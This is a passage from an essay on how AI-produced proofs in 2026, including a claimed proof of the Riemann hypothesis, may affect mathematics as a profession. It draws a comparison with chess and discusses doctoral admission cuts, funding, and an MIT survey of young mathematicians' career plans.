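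Before the results of the summer of 2026, Asvin G. thought machines could not yet take a step like Euler's while working on a problem. In late August, Schneier and Rafi still held a similar view in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). They sorted AI's successes into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and new uses of known techniques, such as the algebraic number theory in the unit distance proof. They wrote that none of these successes needed a substantial new theory, but they were confident that machines would build such theories some day, and guessed "sooner rather than later".

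The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. It uses theta lifts, which mathematicians had known for decades, so it may be another new use of old tools on an enormous scale. Nobody understands it well enough yet to be sure that it contains no new concepts. According to DeepTech, the German Mathematical Society stated in November that mathematics, unlike chess, is not a closed system that training can exhaust. That seems true, and it means that mathematicians will always have further questions, but it doesn't mean that people will answer them.

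Asvin G. imagines two futures if machines learn to invent concepts, and both could happen together. In one, machines explain their proofs in ways that suit human readers. In the other, mathematics splits, with machines proving theorems for use elsewhere and people doing mathematics with one another for pleasure, sometimes putting the computer away as friends do when they play chess. The second would be closer to what happened in chess, but it has no obvious source of salaries for mathematicians.

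In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Dahlgren (2026) expects machine proofs to remain readable, again by analogy with chess. All but a few of Stockfish's moves look standard to an expert, so proofs by a "math engine" should mostly make sense to mathematicians too. The unit distance proof, the latest big result when Dahlgren wrote, fits this prediction, and so does the three-line Jacobian counterexample.

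The comparison fails because a proof can be any length. A chess game usually ends within 60 moves, so a reader can puzzle over the two or three strange ones. Even if all 17 million lines of the Riemann archive were routine, a person would not live long enough to read them carefully.

### How many people live from it

Häggström cites a common estimate that fewer than a hundred elite players earn a decent living from prizes and appearance fees. Several thousand others get by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Vastly more people earn a good income from mathematics, mostly by teaching or doing research. Few chess players therefore had a good income to lose in 1997, and any growth in public interest was a gain. Mathematicians have far more to lose, and money from an audience could hardly replace what taxpayers and students now pay.

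Salaries also influence who takes up a subject. In the late 1990s Häggström's team-mate Mats Eriksson urged him to work seriously on his chess before it was too late. Häggström refused. He said that chess and mathematics gave him the same kind of pleasure, but only mathematics had given him academic positions, a good salary and some respect outside a small circle. If he is right about the future, a young person talented at both will no longer have that reason to choose mathematics. Some will still choose it, as people choose chess now, but probably far fewer.

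Dahlgren is more hopeful about jobs because mathematics has never had so much attention or money. If AI companies care whether anyone understands their proofs, they may create openings for experts who can digest them. According to DeepTech, the Simons Foundation, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme in October for workshops, for checking mathematics that AI helped to produce and for developing professional standards. An unnamed professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire estimates that training one doctoral student there costs at least $500,000 over five years, so $15 million would train at most 30.

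Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think AI will end an "ownership culture" built on being first and publishing a lot. They therefore want university hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. This would help departments find people who understand their subject, since a candidate can't get through an hour of questions by relying on a proof that an AI wrote, but it would not create more posts.

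### Enrolment and jobs in 2026

The clearest sign of trouble so far came in November, when Dartmouth announced that it would admit no new doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28 and would not read the applications it had already received. The programme normally takes seven to nine people a year. The college says it is reviewing the department and has promised current students their full five years of funding, according to Cover News's *顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026).

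AI may be part of the reason, but the evidence is thin. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *It Is a Small Math Program* that Dartmouth is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. The unnamed professor interviewed by a Chinese science newspaper first mentioned falling federal support for theoretical research and the college's changing priorities. The professor also thought that AI was undermining the traditional doctorate, in which a student learns by finding and proving something alone, and that administrators now ask why they should keep such a programme.

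George Washington University had already paused five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, for 2026–27 to make sure it could pay its existing students. Its mathematics department plans to offer funded places again in the autumn 2027 admissions cycle.

Doctoral study is shrinking across the United States, but the decline began before AI's big results in mathematics. New doctoral enrolment in the sciences fell by 10% in 2025, mostly because fewer international students came, according to a New York Times headline listed in MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026). A survey by the Association of American Universities found that 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026), on the conservative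 blog Legal Insurrection, quotes the survey's finding that applications from American students rose by 3% while those from abroad fell by 21%. Universities make most of these offers in the spring, so the events of July can't have caused the drop.

Computer science may be a better guide to how students react to AI. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 14.0% in autumn 2025, although total enrolment in American colleges and universities grew by 1.0%. But graduate programmes also lost international students that year, so worry about AI is only one possible cause.

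None of these figures is for mathematics alone. These sources do not include the number of academic jobs in mathematics that universities advertised or filled in 2026, the number of grants that mathematicians won, or enrolment figures outside the United States. The effect of the 2026 results on the size of the profession is therefore unknown.

Whether mathematics will fare as chess did may stay unknown for some time. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that students will react to worse career prospects by not enrolling, and that the drop may not show for five to seven years because tenure and long training make universities slow to change.

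### What young mathematicians plan

Evidence about people's intentions is better. Three doctoral students at MIT published a survey on 29 October, three weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly American. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) give the main results:

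| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | 69.9% | 9% |
| Chance of getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% | 6.9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

If the 268 respondents were a random sample, the first figure would be accurate to within about six percentage points. But they volunteered, and worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey. The MIT students themselves warn that the sample doesn't represent the profession. Still, levels of worry would have to differ greatly between people who answered and people who didn't for the true balance to be reversed.

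By contrast, many of the more than 20 people interviewed in Philadelphia that summer for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were optimistic. They ranged from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. This group was also small and included people with secure jobs. The interviews took place before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September and its further results in October.

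Dahlgren hopes for jobs in digestion, but more than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave mathematics than only digest and explain what AI had proved, according to DeepTech. Some doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to do this work, and expected AI to take over the explaining as well.

Yet when the survey asked respondents why they had chosen mathematics, their most common answers were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, ahead of solving problems. They seem to want understanding they have worked for. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there.

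Money isn't the only thing driving people away from mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) is a letter from an anonymous doctoral student who loves mathematics but has decided to leave after finishing the degree. The student says that the profession is turning into something "I did not sign up for", and that neither job security nor AI's superiority is the reason for leaving. In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) tells another student who is thinking of leaving that he can't promise anything, but that computers can't do our understanding for us.

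Of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so, and 56% were undecided.
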